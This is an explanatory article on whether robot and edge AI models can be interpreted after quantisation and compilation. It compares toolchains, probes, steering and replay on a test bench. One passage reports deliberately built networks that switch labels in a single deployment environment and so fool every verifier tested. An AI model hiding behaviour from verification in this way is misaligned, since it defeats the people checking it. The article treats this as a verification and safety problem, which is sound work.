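# Interpreting AI models on robots and edge devices: whether it can be done where they run, and what it requires

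## What runs on a robot or edge device, and what it means to interpret it

An edge device is a computer, such as one in a robot, vehicle, camera or phone, that runs a machine-learning model where the model's input data is collected instead of in a data centre. Interpretability is the study of how a trained model gets from its input to its output, including, for example, which part of an image mattered or what the numbers inside the network represent. Most interpretability researchers work on the reference model, which is the model as training produced it, kept at full numerical precision and run on a large development computer.

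Engineers rarely put the reference model on a robot. They round its numbers to save memory and time, merge its operations and compile the result for a particular chip. The resulting deployed model should do the same job, but its arithmetic is slightly different, and the software that runs it usually exposes much less of what happens between input and output. A finding about the reference model may therefore not hold for the deployed model, and anyone who wants to check has to know what the conversion did.

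### From checkpoint to chip

One example is a robot arm that runs a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The company Physical Intelligence presented one such model in *π0.5* (2025). It has 3.36 billion parameters, according to *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026), a benchmark of compressed VLAs. An image encoder and a language model process the images and the instruction once per call. A separate part with 0.43 billion parameters, the action expert, then generates the movements by refining random noise over ten steps.

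Training produces a checkpoint, a file that holds the model's weights (its learned numbers). Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* is a tutorial for getting π0.5 from that file onto an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer built for robots. The developer first converts the checkpoint from JAX to PyTorch, two programming frameworks for neural networks. At this point the model is still an ordinary program, and a researcher can stop it at any layer and print the values computed there. The developer then exports the model to ONNX, a file format that describes the network as a graph of operations such as matrix multiplications and additions. During the export, an NVIDIA library inserts the rounding.

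TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler, then turns the graph into an engine, which here is a file compiled to run one model on one kind of GPU. The build takes 10 to 30 minutes on the Thor. With the engine, a call takes about 49 milliseconds, down from about 132 in PyTorch. An optional check in the tutorial gives the PyTorch and TensorRT versions the same inputs and starting noise, and compares only the movements they output, not the intermediate computations. The expected cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, is about 0.995.

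Precision can vary within one robot's model. In Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's VLA, the build produces eight engines. The image encoder runs at 8 bits, the language model and the action network mostly at 4, and several small components at 16. The loader also removes 12 of the language model's 28 layers, so a researcher who downloaded the published language model would study some layers that the robot does not have.

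A camera that classifies images goes through the same stages on a far smaller scale. The Raspberry Pi AI Camera module contains an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built to run neural-network arithmetic quickly. Raspberry Pi's *Bringing real-time edge AI applications to developers* lists MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, among the ready-made models. To add a new model, developers start with a floating-point PyTorch or TensorFlow network, according to Raspberry Pi's *AI Camera* documentation. Sony's tools quantise the network and compile it to a binary file. A Raspberry Pi then packages that file as firmware, which the camera loads at startup. According to the review *Raspberry Pi's AI Eye*, the sensor computes with 8-bit integers and has about 8 megabytes for firmware, weights and working memory together. Two million weights stored at 32 bits each would fill that memory.

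Models are prepared for phones in a similar way. With ExecuTorch, PyTorch's software for edge devices, a developer exports the model to a graph, optionally quantises it, and delegates all or part of the graph to a backend for the phone's chip. A small runtime then executes the resulting program, as PyTorch's *Architecture and Components* describes.

### Rounding the numbers

Quantisation means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. The common rule, which NVIDIA's *Introduction to Quantization* sets out, has three parts:

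- scale: s = max|w| / q_max
- stored integer: q = round(w / s)
- recovered weight: ŵ = s × q

Here max|w| is the largest absolute value in a group of weights, and q_max is the largest integer available, 2^(b−1) − 1 for b bits. Suppose max|w| is 0.70. With 4 bits, q_max is 7 and s is 0.1, so a weight of 0.33 is stored as the integer 3 and converts back to 0.30, while a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. With 8 bits, q_max is 127 and the same two weights convert back to roughly 0.331 and 0.039.

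The rounding error on a weight is at most half of s, and s grows with the largest weight in the group. One outlier therefore makes the rounding coarser for every weight that shares its scale. Engineers limit this effect by giving each channel or small block of numbers its own scale, and NVIDIA's *Quantization Workflows* describes both options. The π0.5 engine on the Thor uses FP8 and NVFP4, formats that store very short floating-point numbers instead of integers. The scaling is the same, but each scaled number is rounded to the nearest value the format can hold. According to NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes*, 16 numbers share a scale in NVFP4, and the largest storable value is 6.

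While a model processes an input, it computes activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Most interpretability methods work on these. Weight-only quantisation leaves activations at 16 bits, so they change only because the weights used to compute them have changed. Weight-and-activation quantisation rounds both, which lets a chip multiply small integers directly. In the usual shorthand, W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, W8A8 means 8 bits for both, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both. In *FoldQuantVLA*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 and three GR00T models on a Jetson AGX Orin, using W4A4 for the large matrix multiplications in the language model and the action expert. Each number in an activation that enters one of those multiplications is rounded to one of 15 values, the integers from −7 to 7 multiplied by a scale factor. The image encoder and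 several other operations stay in floating point.

A converter can read the largest weight from the checkpoint, but the largest activation depends on what the robot sees. Converters therefore run the model on calibration data, a small set of typical inputs, and record the activation ranges. Google's *Post-training quantization* recommends around 100 to 500 samples. Ho and colleagues used 128 robot observations, and the GR00T tutorial uses ten. If the scale stays fixed after calibration, an unfamiliar scene can push an activation beyond the recorded range, and the chip clips it to the largest storable value. Some schemes compute a new scale while the model runs, as Ho and colleagues do for every token (the vector for one piece of text or image).

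A label such as W4A16 describes a model's file more reliably than the computation that runs on it. Bukhari and colleagues point out that the popular engine llama.cpp runs such files with code that also rounds the activations to 8 bits. They also examined four public releases of VLA quantisation methods and found that three only simulate quantisation, by rounding the numbers and then calculating in floating point. A simulated model is convenient for research because it is still an ordinary program that researchers can inspect. It reproduces the rounding but doesn't use the engine that a robot would use.

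### Between the sensor and the motors

On a robot, the model is one stage in a longer pipeline. In the Jetson AI Lab example, π0.5 receives two camera images of 224 by 224 pixels, eight numbers that describe the state of the arm, and a prompt such as "pick up the red block". It returns an action chunk, which is a batch of future actions, in this case ten actions of seven numbers each. The controller does not have to execute the whole chunk. In tests by Ho and colleagues, the robot executed the first five of π0.5's ten actions, all based on the same earlier images, before the model received new images and generated another chunk.

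This arrangement is a closed loop because each action changes what the robot sees next. A small error in one chunk leaves the gripper slightly out of position, which changes the next images, and the errors can accumulate. The camera classifier has no such loop, since a wrong label on one frame does not alter the next frame. In the camera, a small image processor crops and scales the picture before the accelerator receives it. In Raspberry Pi's object-detection example, software on the host computer then drops low-confidence detections and smooths the rest over time, so the screen can show different results from the network's output.

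Researchers usually test VLAs in a closed loop in simulation first. The standard benchmark is *LIBERO* (2023), a set of manipulation tasks originally built to study lifelong learning. The usual version has four suites of ten tasks, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed. Full-precision policies already score 93 to 98% in the tests by Bukhari and colleagues, which leaves little room for differences between models.

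### Methods of interpretation and the access they need

A heatmap marks the parts of an image that most influenced an output. The simplest way to make one is to cover a patch of the image, run the model again and measure how much the output changes, then repeat this for every other patch. This requires being able to set the model's inputs and read its outputs. Other heatmaps use gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a tiny change in each pixel. Computing gradients requires working backwards from output to input, with the activations from the forward run still in memory. Some gradient methods also read the activations of a chosen layer.

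The remaining methods assume that a model represents things as directions in its activations. A direction that stands for something recognisable, such as a gripper closing, is called a feature. A probe is a small model, often linear, trained to estimate one quantity from the activations. Training one requires recorded activations with labels, such as whether each attempt succeeded. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a failed attempt, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

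A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. People then inspect the features to work out what each one represents. SAEs need a lot of data, and open robot datasets are small, so Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) interpreted individual neurons instead in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*.

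Probes and SAEs read activations without changing them, so they can't show whether a quantity they detect affects the robot's movements. Steering can, because it changes the activations while the model runs. Häon and colleagues chose groups of neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "low", held them at a fixed value, and measured how the arm's motion changed. In OpenVLA, a PyTorch model, they did this with a hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a given layer runs. For π0-FAST, an older relative of π0.5 written in JAX, they rewrote the layer itself.

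| Method | What it gives | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap made by covering patches | Image regions that affect the output | Inputs and outputs |
| Heatmap made from gradients | The same, usually with far fewer runs | Gradients, sometimes activations too |
| Probe | An estimate of one chosen quantity | Activations, with labels for training |
| SAE | A set of candidate features | Activations, in large numbers |
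| Steering | Evidence of what a feature does | The power to write activations back |

A reference model in PyTorch allows all of this, but the AI Camera allows very little of it. Applications receive the output tensors, which are the arrays of numbers that the network produces. Raspberry Pi makes the input tensor available only for debugging, and developers who convert the model with the recommended memory-saving option can't get the input tensor at all.

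### On the device, on a bench, or on the reference model

Analysis on the device runs extra computation on the robot or camera itself while the device is operating. It uses the real inputs and arithmetic, but it takes memory and time that the model also needs. A Thor with up to 128 gigabytes of memory may have some to spare, while a sensor with 8 megabytes has almost none.

Analysis of the reference model is at the far end of the range, with easy access but a different computation from the robot's. This can be true even when an experiment uses a physical robot. Häon and colleagues steered a real UR5 arm, but they ran the model, π0-FAST, in unconverted JAX code on an NVIDIA A4500, a workstation GPU. Their experiment shows that steering can alter a real arm's movements, but not whether the same neurons would have the same effect in a quantised engine.

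The bench is between the two. There, the deployed model runs in a laboratory on inputs recorded from the robot, and no motors depend on its output. Running a model again on recorded inputs is called replay. The bench needs the same kind of chip as the robot, as well as the same model file. NVIDIA's *Exporting to ONNX / TensorRT* warns that a TensorRT engine built for one GPU may run badly or not at all on another. Even software that runs on both can calculate differently. Ho and colleagues found that on an H100, a data-centre GPU, their 4-bit multiplications ran as 8-bit ones. Bukhari and colleagues, who used more portable files, ran identical 4-bit models on an H100, a smaller L4 and a Jetson AGX Thor, and success or failure matched across the three in 90 to 99% of episodes. For π0.5, the recording must also include the random noise that the action expert started from, or the same images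 will produce different movements.

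## Reasons to analyse a model on the machine that runs it, and reasons not to

An engineer who finds that a probe can predict a robot model's failures will want to rely on the probe while the robot is working, even if the robot runs a converted model. The argument for analysing the deployed model has three steps:

1. A safety finding concerns one particular computation.
2. Conversion changes the computation.
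3. So someone must either show that the finding carries over to the converted model or make the finding again there.

A result about the original model may not hold for the model that runs on the device, even if the result is a mathematical proof. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, studied verifiers, which are programs that try to prove, for example, that a network gives every input in a small region the same label. The proofs concern a network computed with exact real numbers, but computers round. In double precision 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, and in single precision it equals 0. The order of operations can also change a result, so *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) treats knowing that order as necessary for verifying a floating-point network. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in most environments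 but switch their labels in one, and these misled every verifier they tested. The networks were deliberate attacks, so they show how far a deployed model can differ from its original, and an ordinary conversion may change it much less.

The second step is an empirical premise that engineers have to check for each conversion. The converted model sometimes reproduces the original's outputs bit for bit, but this is unusual on edge devices. According to *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026), formal guarantees obtained on ordinary computers and servers break when engineers port the model to other hardware.

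### Showing that a finding carries over

Aviation safety engineers have worked out the third step in the most detail. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks developers to validate every conversion of a trained model and verify that none has harmed the properties they established earlier. Developers must also assess how the training computer differs from the target platform, unless they repeat the complete verification on the target.

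Repeating everything is expensive. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a cheaper route. Suppose a model estimates distances and may be wrong by at most 10 metres on any test input. If the trained model's worst error is 7 metres, the converted model can differ from it by up to 3 metres and still meet the limit:

worst error of converted model ≤ worst error of trained model + largest difference between the two

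The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, found that converted models could keep the required properties in industrial examples, even at reduced precision. This is good evidence that findings can carry over, but it covers only outputs on a test set.

Similar reasoning would work for a linear probe. The probe's score is w·h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are learned numbers. If conversion moves h by a distance of at most δ, the score changes by at most ‖w‖δ, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the original score exceeds the warning threshold by more than ‖w‖δ, the probe will still give the warning after conversion. But measuring δ requires reading the deployed model's activations at least once, and many engines don't expose them.

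EASA doesn't ask for such a check in its concept paper. When a developer moves an approved model to a new chip, the tests of performance, stability and robustness apply again. But EASA expects no change for the objectives on explaining the model during development, so the developer can reuse the earlier evidence. EASA in effect assumes that these explanations transfer more easily than behaviour does.

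These rules are also unfinished. EUROCAE (2026), a European body that writes aviation standards, still lists its machine-learning standard ED-324 as under development. Robot makers have less guidance. The EU Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and covers machines with "self-evolving behavior", but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it doesn't describe how to certify them. A worked example for road vehicles from the British standards body BSI assesses a model that recognises traffic signs and assumes that other work deals with faults in the hardware and software platform. It's unclear whether the model assessment or the platform work should cover an error introduced by converting the model.

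### Practical reasons to work on the robot

Analysis on a bench would satisfy the three-step argument, so the reasons for doing the work on the robot itself are practical.

Some faults occur only with one sensor or in one building. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) points out that VLAs remain highly sensitive to lighting, the position and appearance of objects, and other details of a scene. Designers may be unable to anticipate the resulting failures, and a laboratory can't reproduce a detail that nobody has noticed. EASA also wants models tested while connected to their sensors, and notes that a function approved for one airport may need approval again for another.

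A warning also has to arrive before the robot does any damage. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* puts the full cycle from perception to action at 250 milliseconds for a robot model that Google DeepMind released in 2025. A monitor in a data centre would have to receive the data, process it and reply within roughly that time. Some failures are less urgent. Agia distinguishes erratic movement, which a monitor should catch quickly, from stalling or drifting off task, for which a slower check is good enough.

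Network connections also fail. Google DeepMind (2025) gave this as a reason for running the model locally, and repeats it for the successor, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*. A live monitor that depends on the network stops working when the connection fails, whereas an investigator trying to explain a past failure can wait for the robot to reconnect.

Finally, some recordings are too private or too large to send elsewhere. Cameras in a warehouse film the people who work there, and the employer may have no right to pass the images on. Size is a good reason not to upload raw sensor data. NVIDIA sells a link between sensors and robot computers that scales to hundreds of gigabits per second, and 100 gigabits per second is 45 terabytes an hour. The model's inputs are far smaller, so size is a poor reason not to upload them. The two images that π0.5 takes per call occupy about 0.3 megabytes uncompressed,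 so four calls a second would produce a little over 4 gigabytes an hour.

### Would a laboratory or an outside observer be enough?

Robotics researchers already do much of their analysis on recordings. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compared its failure detector with three others that were too slow for a working robot, so those three were run on replays. If that is good enough for research, a company could record the model's inputs on site and analyse them elsewhere.

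Even on a bench with the right chip, a replay may not match the original run exactly, because some chips execute operations in an order that varies from run to run. Whether engineers replay the inputs through the deployed engine or the reference model matters more. Engineers who use the deployed engine accept the three-step argument and reject only the need to do the work on the robot. If they use the reference model, they still need evidence that it agrees with the deployed engine.

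A more radical objection is that nobody needs to look inside the model. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which covers aircraft, allows engineers to treat the ported model as a black box and verify its accuracy and running time. External monitors can then detect failures during operation. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, checks whether successive action chunks are consistent and uses a vision-language model to judge the robot's progress from video. It detected over 97% of failures in the policies Agia tested, without reading any activations.

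Device makers are investing in outside monitoring too. NVIDIA's Halos system can use cameras mounted around a building to supervise robots. In one of NVIDIA's examples, an autonomous forklift loading a trailer may slow to a crawl or stop because its sensors register the trailer walls as obstacles. When the outside cameras show that nobody is in the loading area, Halos mutes the forklift's onboard safety system until a worker enters. Merely stopping at an obstacle "is not enough for a humanoid robot", NVIDIA's Amit Goel said in a report by Quartz (2026).

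The outside cameras also depend on AI, and NVIDIA acknowledges that dimmed lights can make their detections unreliable. Halos therefore includes another monitor that checks the camera images and returns control to the onboard safety functions if the images deteriorate. This is a sensible design for preventing accidents, but it doesn't show why the robot's own model went wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) give the need for such an explanation as their main reason for reading activations. Agia agrees that monitoring alone doesn't explain behaviour, and explains it by tracing successes and failures to particular training demonstrations.

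Behavioural tests can also miss changes inside a model. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded a language model's weights to 7 bits. The model then predicted text slightly better than before, but nearly a fifth of its active SAE features had degraded. This matters to a team that uses those features to monitor or explain the model, but not to one that relies only on behavioural tests, provided that the tests cover what the robot will meet on site. Agia's list of sensitivities is a reason to doubt that they do.

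### Delay, unreliable methods and secrecy

Seligmann and colleagues warn that the delay added by analysis on the robot can itself disturb closed-loop control and push the robot into unfamiliar situations, so a slow monitor could cause the kind of failure it is meant to detect. The best way to limit this delay is to read values that the model already computes. Their detector compares the features just before the model's output layer with those from the training data. This takes at most one extra pass through the model, which can run while the robot's actions are being generated. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes a related approach, in which linear probes estimate the robot's progress from the model's activations without a second large model. Engineers can measure the remaining delay on each robot.

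A harder problem is that interpretability methods are unreliable even on a development computer. Duan cites a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Moving such a method onto a robot won't make its explanations more trustworthy, but the problem is just as serious for the reference model, so it gives no reason to prefer analysing that one. It matters less for a failure monitor, which engineers can score against real failures without knowing what its features mean, than for an explanation of a failure, which needs further evidence. Ahmed and colleagues look for such evidence by steering features and observing how the robot's actions change.

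Manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep outsiders from seeing a model's internals, which could help a competitor copy it. NVIDIA shares its application note on using its robot computer and Halos for safety only under a non-disclosure agreement, and Google DeepMind offers Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 only to trusted testers. Neither restriction is specifically about activations, but both would apply to an outside analyst.

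Access to a model's activations also creates security risks. An interface that exposes them could leak information about what the cameras saw, and one that allows steering could let an intruder alter the robot's movements. Szász and colleagues also show that an attacker who knows enough about the deployment environment can hide harmful behaviour from a verifier. But a verifier needs the same knowledge to check the deployed model, so keeping it secret hinders the verifier as well as the attacker. Manufacturers could let people read activations on the robot but change them only on a test bench, and could give inspectors access under contract.

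NVIDIA already runs an inspection scheme that could serve as a template. Its experts inspect a partner's product and issue a report, which the partner takes to an outside certifier such as TÜV Rheinland. Because these experts inspect products built on NVIDIA's own platform, most of the independence would have to come from the outside certifier.

### A robot that fails in one warehouse

Suppose a company runs the same robot arm, with the same model file, in twelve warehouses. It works well in eleven, but in the twelfth, which has a skylight, the gripper often closes a few centimetres short of the box. This could have at least four causes.

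The light may be unlike anything in the training data, causing the policy to misjudge where the box is. The reference model would then make the same mistake on the recorded images, and engineers could study that mistake with any method available in PyTorch.

The bright light may instead push an activation beyond its calibrated range, so the chip clips it. The deployed model would then propose a wrong movement where the reference model would propose the right one. A bench with the same chip and engine could show this difference, and if the engine exposes its activations, comparing them with the reference model's could help locate the source.

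The third possibility lies outside the neural network. Many VLAs output movements on a normalised scale, and a configuration key selects the statistics that convert them to physical units:

movement = q₀₁ + z × (q₉₉ − q₀₁)

Here z is the model's output, and q₀₁ and q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in a dataset. With percentiles of −3 and 5 centimetres, an output of 0.75 means 3 centimetres forward. If a technician has mistakenly copied the key for a dataset with percentiles of −2 and 2 centimetres, the same output moves the arm only 1 centimetre. Tai (2026) tested such mix-ups in *Same Weights, Different Robot* by replaying recorded demonstrations in the LIBERO simulator. In one suite, all 28 demonstrations succeeded with the right key, but only 2 did with a plausible wrong one. No model ran in this test, so it isolates the effect of the key but doesn't show how a policy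 would react once the arm was in the wrong place. A technician could find the mistake by comparing the configuration files, without using interpretability methods.

Lastly, another program on that robot's computer may be slowing the model down, so that its commands arrive late. This delay would not show up in the reference model or on a test bench where nothing else is running.

| Possible cause | Reference model, recorded images | Deployed model on a bench | Robot on site |
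|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar light | Wrong movement, with full access to internals | Wrong movement | Wrong movement |
| Clipped activation | Correct movement | Wrong movement, if chip and engine match | Wrong movement |
| Wrong configuration key | Correct output | Wrong command, if the bench uses the site's configuration | Wrong command |
| Late commands | Correct movement | Correct movement, unless the bench copies the load | Delay visible in the timing records |

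The robot on site shows a fault in every row, but the first two causes produce faults that look the same from outside. Engineers need the reference model or the bench to tell those two causes apart, but on site they can cover the skylight and see whether the gripper reaches the box.

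## What compiling for an accelerator removes or changes

In the warehouse example, engineers could locate a clipped activation by comparing the reference model's activations with the deployed model's, if the engine exposed the latter. Whether it does depends mostly on choices developers make before compiling the model. Compilation removes several kinds of access, and developers can restore most of them, though sometimes only by compiling a slightly different program.

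### Merged operations

In ordinary PyTorch, each operation writes its result to memory and the next one reads it back. On an accelerator, these reads and writes can take longer than the arithmetic, so compilers merge neighbouring operations, which is called fusion. A fused operation keeps its intermediate results in small, fast storage beside the arithmetic units and writes only the final result to memory. TensorRT fuses layers whenever it can in the first phase of a build, according to NVIDIA's *Layer Fusion Catalog*.

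In an image-network example from NVIDIA's *Engine Tools and Debugging*, one engine layer replaces seven operations of the ONNX graph: a convolution (which slides small filters over the image), a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), a max-pooling step (which keeps the largest number in each neighbourhood), and four conversions to or from low-precision numbers. The layer takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns 64 channels of 56 by 56. If the convolution and the pooling each halve the width and height, the convolution's result has 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816 numbers. None of them reaches main memory, so a probe trained on that result in PyTorch has no input in the engine.

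Some merges are reversible. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image networks, becomes a fixed rescaling after training:

y = γ(u − μ)/σ + β

Here u is one channel of a convolution's output, and the Greek letters are constants. A converter can fold these constants into the convolution's weights, so that the chip computes y without computing u. An analyst can still recover u as μ + σ(y − β)/γ, unless γ is zero. Developers can also turn off the folding in the Neural Processing SDK converters described in Qualcomm's *Tools*.

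A ReLU can't be reversed, because an output of 0 could have come from −0.1 or −10. To recover its input, an analyst has to start from the nearest earlier tensor that the engine writes out and repeat the missing operations on a development computer, using the engine's rounded weights. The results should be close to the chip's but may not match exactly.

Even a tensor that reaches memory may be overwritten during the run. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* explains that TensorRT gives the same block of memory to several activations that it doesn't need at the same time. To read an activation, a program therefore has to copy it before the engine overwrites it.

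### Requesting a value can change the program

TensorRT offers three ways to get an intermediate tensor out, and developers have to choose before the build:

- They can make the tensor an output of the network. The application must then reserve memory for it in advance.
- They can mark it as a debug tensor, which the application can switch on or off while the engine is in use. When it is off, the cost is small. But the mark can prevent a fusion that would have removed the tensor, so the engine may be slower.
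- They can mark all unfused tensors at once. This leaves the fusions in place and preserves speed, but it exposes only tensors that survive fusion, and not quite all of those.

The unfused tensors also have internal names that don't match those in TensorRT's Engine Inspector, which lists an engine's layers. By default, the inspector prints only layer names. To see which original operations went into a layer, the developer must request detailed information when building the engine.

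Requesting a particular tensor can change the compiled program, affecting the values it computes as well as its speed. A fused operation may hold an intermediate result at high precision until it finishes, whereas an unfused one may round the result before writing it to memory.

Rebuilding the engine from the same model can also change it. TensorRT times several implementations of each layer and picks the fastest, and other work on the GPU can affect the timings. Two builds may therefore add numbers in different orders and give slightly different outputs. NVIDIA provides an editable timing cache that lets developers force the same choices in every build.

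These differences matter if a manufacturer ships a fast engine and later builds a second one with debug tensors to investigate a failure. Shipping the engine with the debug tensors included but switched off is safer. If that engine is too slow, engineers can run both engines on the same recorded inputs and compare the outputs. NVIDIA says that a built engine gives the same output for the same input in the same runtime environment, apart from a few cases such as layers that generate random numbers, so outside those cases a difference between the two engines' outputs would come from the build. If the outputs are close but not identical, the internal features may still differ, as they did in Duan's 7-bit language model.

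### Hooks and gradients

A PyTorch hook can both read a layer's activations and replace them. A compiled engine runs a fixed graph of tensor operations, with nowhere to attach a new Python function. TensorRT's nearest substitute is a debug listener, a function that the engine calls with each debug tensor it produces. The listener receives a read-only pointer to the data, so it can pass activations to a probe or an SAE but can't change them to steer the model.

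To steer a compiled model, developers can put the intervention into the graph before they export it. One operation covers the common cases:

h′ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + c

Here h is the activation, m and c are extra inputs to the model, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. When m and c are both zero, h′ equals h and the model behaves normally. Setting c to a multiple of a feature's direction strengthens that feature. Setting m to 1 and c to the desired values for chosen neurons holds those neurons fixed, as Häon and colleagues did with OpenVLA. The extra operation may itself stop the compiler from fusing operations, so it needs to be in the engine that the manufacturer tests and ships.

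TensorRT also has a refitter, which replaces weights in a finished engine. Adding a constant vector to a layer's output is the same as adding it to the layer's bias, so refitting a bias can steer the model without adding an input to the engine. But the change applies to every call until the next refit, and no other thread may use the refitter at the same time.

Compiling removes more of what gradient heatmaps need, because they depend on a backward pass and deployment tools normally export only the forward computation. In an example in PyTorch's *Inspector APIs*, the exported graph has no backward pass. Even with a backward pass, the engine would need to keep activations that it normally overwrites.

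Quantisation also makes the exact gradient through rounded activations zero almost everywhere. Rounding with a fixed scale produces a step function, whose slope is zero on each step and undefined at the edges. Researchers who train quantised models usually treat the rounding as if it had a slope of 1. An analyst can do the same with a simulated quantised model in PyTorch, but the gradient then describes an approximation of the engine. Heatmaps made by covering patches of the input don't need gradients, so they can be computed on the engine itself.

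### Sections handed to a vendor's chip

When ExecuTorch delegates part of a model to a phone's accelerator, that part becomes a single step in the program. Developers can log intermediate results only from operations outside the delegated parts, according to PyTorch's *Debugging Models in ExecuTorch*. If the whole network is delegated as one part, they get only the final output. Release notes for ExecuTorch, reproduced by Safety CLI, mention an interface for logging intermediate results inside delegated parts, but access would still depend on what each chip's backend supports.

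ExecuTorch's tools work well for operations outside the delegates. The developer can save a file called an ETRecord during export, and the runtime can write another, an ETDump, when the model runs. PyTorch's *Introduction to the ExecuTorch Developer Tools* compares them to a program's debug symbols and its core dump. Together they let the developer trace a number computed on the phone to the line of PyTorch code it came from, and compare each operation's result with the exported model's. The model file can stay the same, but the runtime needs tracing code and a spare memory buffer for the results.

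A developer can sometimes inspect a delegated section with the chip vendor's tools. If ExecuTorch has delegated to Core ML, Apple's established framework for running models, PyTorch explains how to extract the Core ML package from the ExecuTorch file. Apple's *Debugging And Performance Utilities* describes an inspector that adds the results of chosen operations to the model's outputs and runs the modified model, on a connected iPhone if necessary. Apple still labels these tools experimental. The example in Apple's documentation runs on the CPU, which may round numbers differently from the Neural Engine, Apple's accelerator.

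Intermediate activations are harder to read from the Neural Engine itself. In *Is there a supported way to capture per-node intermediate outputs*, a question on Apple's developer site, a programmer reports that a compiled model running on it gave the right final output. But the intermediate activations stayed in the accelerator's own memory, and a request for one of them seemed to fail an operating system permission check. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with a chip designed to keep intermediate results close to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

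Apple's newer framework, Core AI, should make this easier. The *Core AI Debugger*, a beta for macOS 27, compiles a model for a paired device, runs it there, shows the intermediate values and scores how closely they match a reference run. It's unclear whether this works for every value on the Neural Engine, or whether reading a value changes how the model runs. A Python tool can also read chosen operations from a deployed Core AI model. According to Apple's *Debugging*, developers using the current preview must first switch on the debug information that identifies each operation.

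### How the toolchains compare

Qualcomm makes accelerators for phones and robots. Its *Debugging Tools* describes an accuracy debugger that compares results layer by layer between the original framework and the target chip. Qualcomm's older *Snapdragon Neural Processing Engine SDK* lists a debug option that saves the output of every layer. In *Get intermediate layer outputs*, which covers its Cloud AI accelerators for data centres, Qualcomm warns that the compiler won't fuse a layer whose output the developer has asked to save. It is safer to assume that the phone and robot tools do the same until developers have compared outputs with the option on and off.

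LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, is Google's engine for running models on phones and other small devices. *Tools*, from Qualcomm's guide to running LiteRT models on its chips, describes a program that runs a model on either the CPU or the accelerator and saves the outputs. Comparing the CPU's outputs with the accelerator's can show that they differ, but not where in the model the difference arises. To find where, a developer can declare an intermediate tensor as an output before converting the model. This method isn't specific to LiteRT and is the closest there is to a portable one.

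| Toolchain | What a developer can read | Does asking change the compiled model? |
|---|---|---|
| TensorRT, chosen tensors | Tensors marked before the build | It can, by preventing fusions |
| TensorRT, all unfused tensors | Most tensors that survive fusion | The fusions stay the same |
| ExecuTorch | Results outside delegates | No, but the runtime needs tracing code |
| Core ML Tools | Chosen operations | Yes, they become extra outputs |
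| Core AI | Chosen operations, on a paired device | Unclear |
| Qualcomm's phone and robot tools | Layer outputs, compared with the original | Unclear, but likely |
| LiteRT on a Qualcomm chip | The model's outputs | Yes, if the developer adds an output |

These tools are mainly for finding numerical errors, so none of them is a general replacement for PyTorch's hooks. A developer can use the tools to read values but usually has to add any steering to the graph.

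A manufacturer could instead ship an engine whose source code is open. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) present one, vla.cpp, which runs eleven VLAs, and use its intermediate tensors to locate numerical discrepancies. It is slower than TensorRT, at least for some models. In a matched test of GR00T N1.7 on an NVIDIA workstation GPU, a call took 130.2 milliseconds in vla.cpp and 70.5 in TensorRT. Their success rates in simulation were similar, at 96 and 98 out of 100 attempts. Almost 60 extra milliseconds per call is a lot for a robot that has to react quickly, but may be acceptable for one that moves slowly or executes long action chunks.

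### Files tied to one chip and software version

By default, a TensorRT engine loads only with the exact version of TensorRT that built it, down to the build number, and only on a GPU with the same compute capability, NVIDIA's version number for a GPU's features. NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility* explains that developers can relax both restrictions at build time, though the engine usually runs slower as a result. But the option to run an engine on other GPUs isn't available on JetPack or DRIVE OS, the software for NVIDIA's robot and vehicle computers.

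If a software update replaces TensorRT, the manufacturer may have to rebuild the engine, and the new engine may use different implementations for some layers. Findings about the old engine then need rechecking on the new one, even though the weights haven't changed. To keep the old engine usable, the manufacturer can archive the engine file, the matching runtime, the ONNX graph and the timing cache, and keep a spare robot computer that runs them.

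An engine file contains executable code, and NVIDIA advises against loading one from an untrusted source. An outside inspector who doesn't fully trust the manufacturer should therefore run the file on an isolated machine.

### A change of coordinates

Sometimes the engine exposes an activation but stores it in a different form. Quantisation methods often transform activations before rounding them, to limit the effect of outliers. The engine then stores z = Tx instead of the activation x, where T is an invertible matrix. To compensate, the converter replaces the next layer's weights W with WT⁻¹. Before rounding, the layer's result stays the same, because WT⁻¹z = WT⁻¹Tx = Wx.

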